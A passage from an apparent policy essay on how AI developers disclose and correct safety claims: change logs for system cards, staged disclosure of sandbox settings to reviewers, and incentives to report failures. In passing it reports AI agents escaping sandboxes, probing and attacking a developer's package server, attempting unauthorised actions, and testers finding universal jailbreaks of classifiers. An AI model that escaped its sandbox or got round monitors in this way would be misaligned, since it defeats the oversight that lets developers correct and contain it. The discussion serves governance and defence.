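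Sidhpurwala and colleagues give an example change log for an invented health chatbot that users have been tricking into giving dangerous medical advice by mentioning celebrity wellness trends. The developer gives the problem a number, strengthens two safeguards and publishes a new version of the card, dated 23 July 2025, which lists the parts that changed. The log records what changed in the product, but it has no place to record that a sentence in the previous card was wrong. Someone who relied on the June card needs to know whether its description of the safeguards was true at the time. The entry also links to an incident report that only the company's staff can open.

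The safety card from Chae and colleagues has fields for the dates of the last update and the next scheduled review. Those dates would help a reader spot an old card, but they would not show which sentence had changed.

Delaney and colleagues propose giving developers 14 days to update a regulator when new evidence undermines their safety case. If the same deadline applied to public system cards, OpenAI would have had to correct the GPT-5.6 card by 4 August 2026, 14 days after it disclosed the attack. It would have missed that deadline by at least three weeks.

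### Whether the details would help attackers

A developer could object that publishing a sandbox's settings helps an attacker find its weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues take this concern seriously and distinguish methods of training a model to behave well, which generally reveal no particular weakness, from safeguards such as monitors and classifiers, whose details might. Delaney and colleagues point out that a misbehaving model might also get hold of the information. This is a particular problem for sandboxes, because the most likely attacker is the agent inside, and developers train their models on large amounts of published text.

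Most of the proposals answer this with staged disclosure, in which the public gets an outline and trusted reviewers get the rest. Sidhpurwala and colleagues sum up their version as "open design and closed exploit details". Under STREAM, an outside body that has seen the withheld details adds its own statement to the report. For a network control, the division might look like this:

| Information | Who receives it |
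|---|---|
| Dates, number of runs, whether the internet was reachable, number of known failures, who checked | Everyone |
| How an agent got out | Reviewers at once, and everyone after the developer fixes the flaw |
| Exact addresses, software versions, alarm thresholds and full logs | Reviewers only |

None of these proposals measures how often published details help an attacker. Some evidence suggests that sharing details confidentially with reviewers helps the defender, but it does not support publishing them in full. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found several ways around them, including universal jailbreaks (methods that defeat a model's safeguards on many subjects), and the companies used the findings to strengthen the classifiers.

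Sidhpurwala and colleagues base their case for wider openness on the history of open-source software, where they say public scrutiny exposed more flaws and got them fixed faster. The comparison is weaker for a private sandbox, because only the developer can repair its own network settings, while any of the many organisations running an open-source program can propose a repair.

Secrecy has also worked poorly, at least against capable agents. OpenAI's agents found a route to its package server by looking around, and began attacking it in May, two months before the company publicly described the server's role. Hiding the server's existence would therefore have given little protection from them, though withholding an unfixed flaw in it might have slowed an outsider.

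Staged disclosure also needs enough reviewers. The confidential panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would have five to seven members and handle at most five papers per conference cycle in its trial period. Reviewing a single developer's risk report could take such a panel a year. Members would also have to stand aside if they had worked with the developer in the previous five years, and the field has few qualified people, who are often connected to the companies.

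If even a confidential reviewer can't see the evidence, Vishwarupe's team would require the developer to narrow the claim. It could stay in the paper as background but could not support a conclusion that the safeguards were adequate. The developer could still write "we restricted network access in ways we cannot describe", but not "our network restrictions prevented escape". This rule seems right, and it gives developers a reason to find a confidential reviewer.

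### Whether developers would stop reporting failures

A developer can avoid contradicting itself by leaving an incident out of its report. Wang's team chose to include section 3.1.4 and then appeared in headlines about a rogue AI. If critics punish every visible contradiction, developers may learn to omit the bad result and keep the reassuring sentence. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, raise a related worry that developers required to publish unflattering findings may stop examining their own practices closely. That would be worse than omitting a known failure, because even the developer wouldn't know the failure had happened.

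It is hard to tell how often this happens. Mamirov and colleagues attribute poor documentation to cost, trade secrets, badly coordinated teams, competing standards and weak accountability, but their survey can't separate these causes. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an index in which AI developers averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency in 2025, with the leading developers' scores falling over the year. Either fear of criticism or fiercer competition could explain the fall.

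Public criticism doesn't always stop developers from disclosing problems. After Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for exposing its models' reasoning to graders, Anthropic disclosed more sources of exposure, and OpenAI disclosed a similar error. But both companies already published far more than most, and outsiders can't tell which developers found such an error and didn't disclose it.

A form with a fixed field for known failures would make it riskier for a developer to omit an incident. In ordinary prose, the developer can leave one out without writing anything false. On the form, it would have to describe the incident, leave the field visibly blank, or write "none", which would be false and possibly unlawful. The field covers only failures the developer knows about, so a regulator would also have to require developers to look for failures.

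Protecting developers who promptly correct errors would give honest ones a reason to fill in the field. A regulator could waive the penalty for a wrong sentence if the developer corrected it within, say, 14 days of learning of the error, kept the old wording visible and explained the cause. The protection should cover only the sentence, so a developer whose agents broke into another company would still be responsible for the break-in. A developer whose staff knew the sentence was false when they published it would get no protection. California's good-faith exception offers no extra reward for a quick correction.

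Compulsory incident reporting would reduce the advantage of staying silent, since competitors would have to report their failures too. The threshold would need to be low enough to cover a sandbox escape that hurts nobody. Delaney and colleagues recommend a deliberately low threshold for the misbehaviour that developers include in their internal-use reports, so that a model's attempt at an unauthorised action counts even if it caused no harm. When every developer has dozens of entries, a single entry no longer makes one of them look careless. The drawback is that somebody has to sort through many trivial reports.

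Confidential reports would spare developers bad publicity, but outsiders couldn't compare the reports with the published control statements. The regulator would have to make that comparison and order a public correction where the two conflict. None of the proposals includes evidence that developers become more candid under such rules. The closest is a 2005 finding, cited by Charnock and colleagues, that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, but this doesn't show that they become more willing to admit mistakes.
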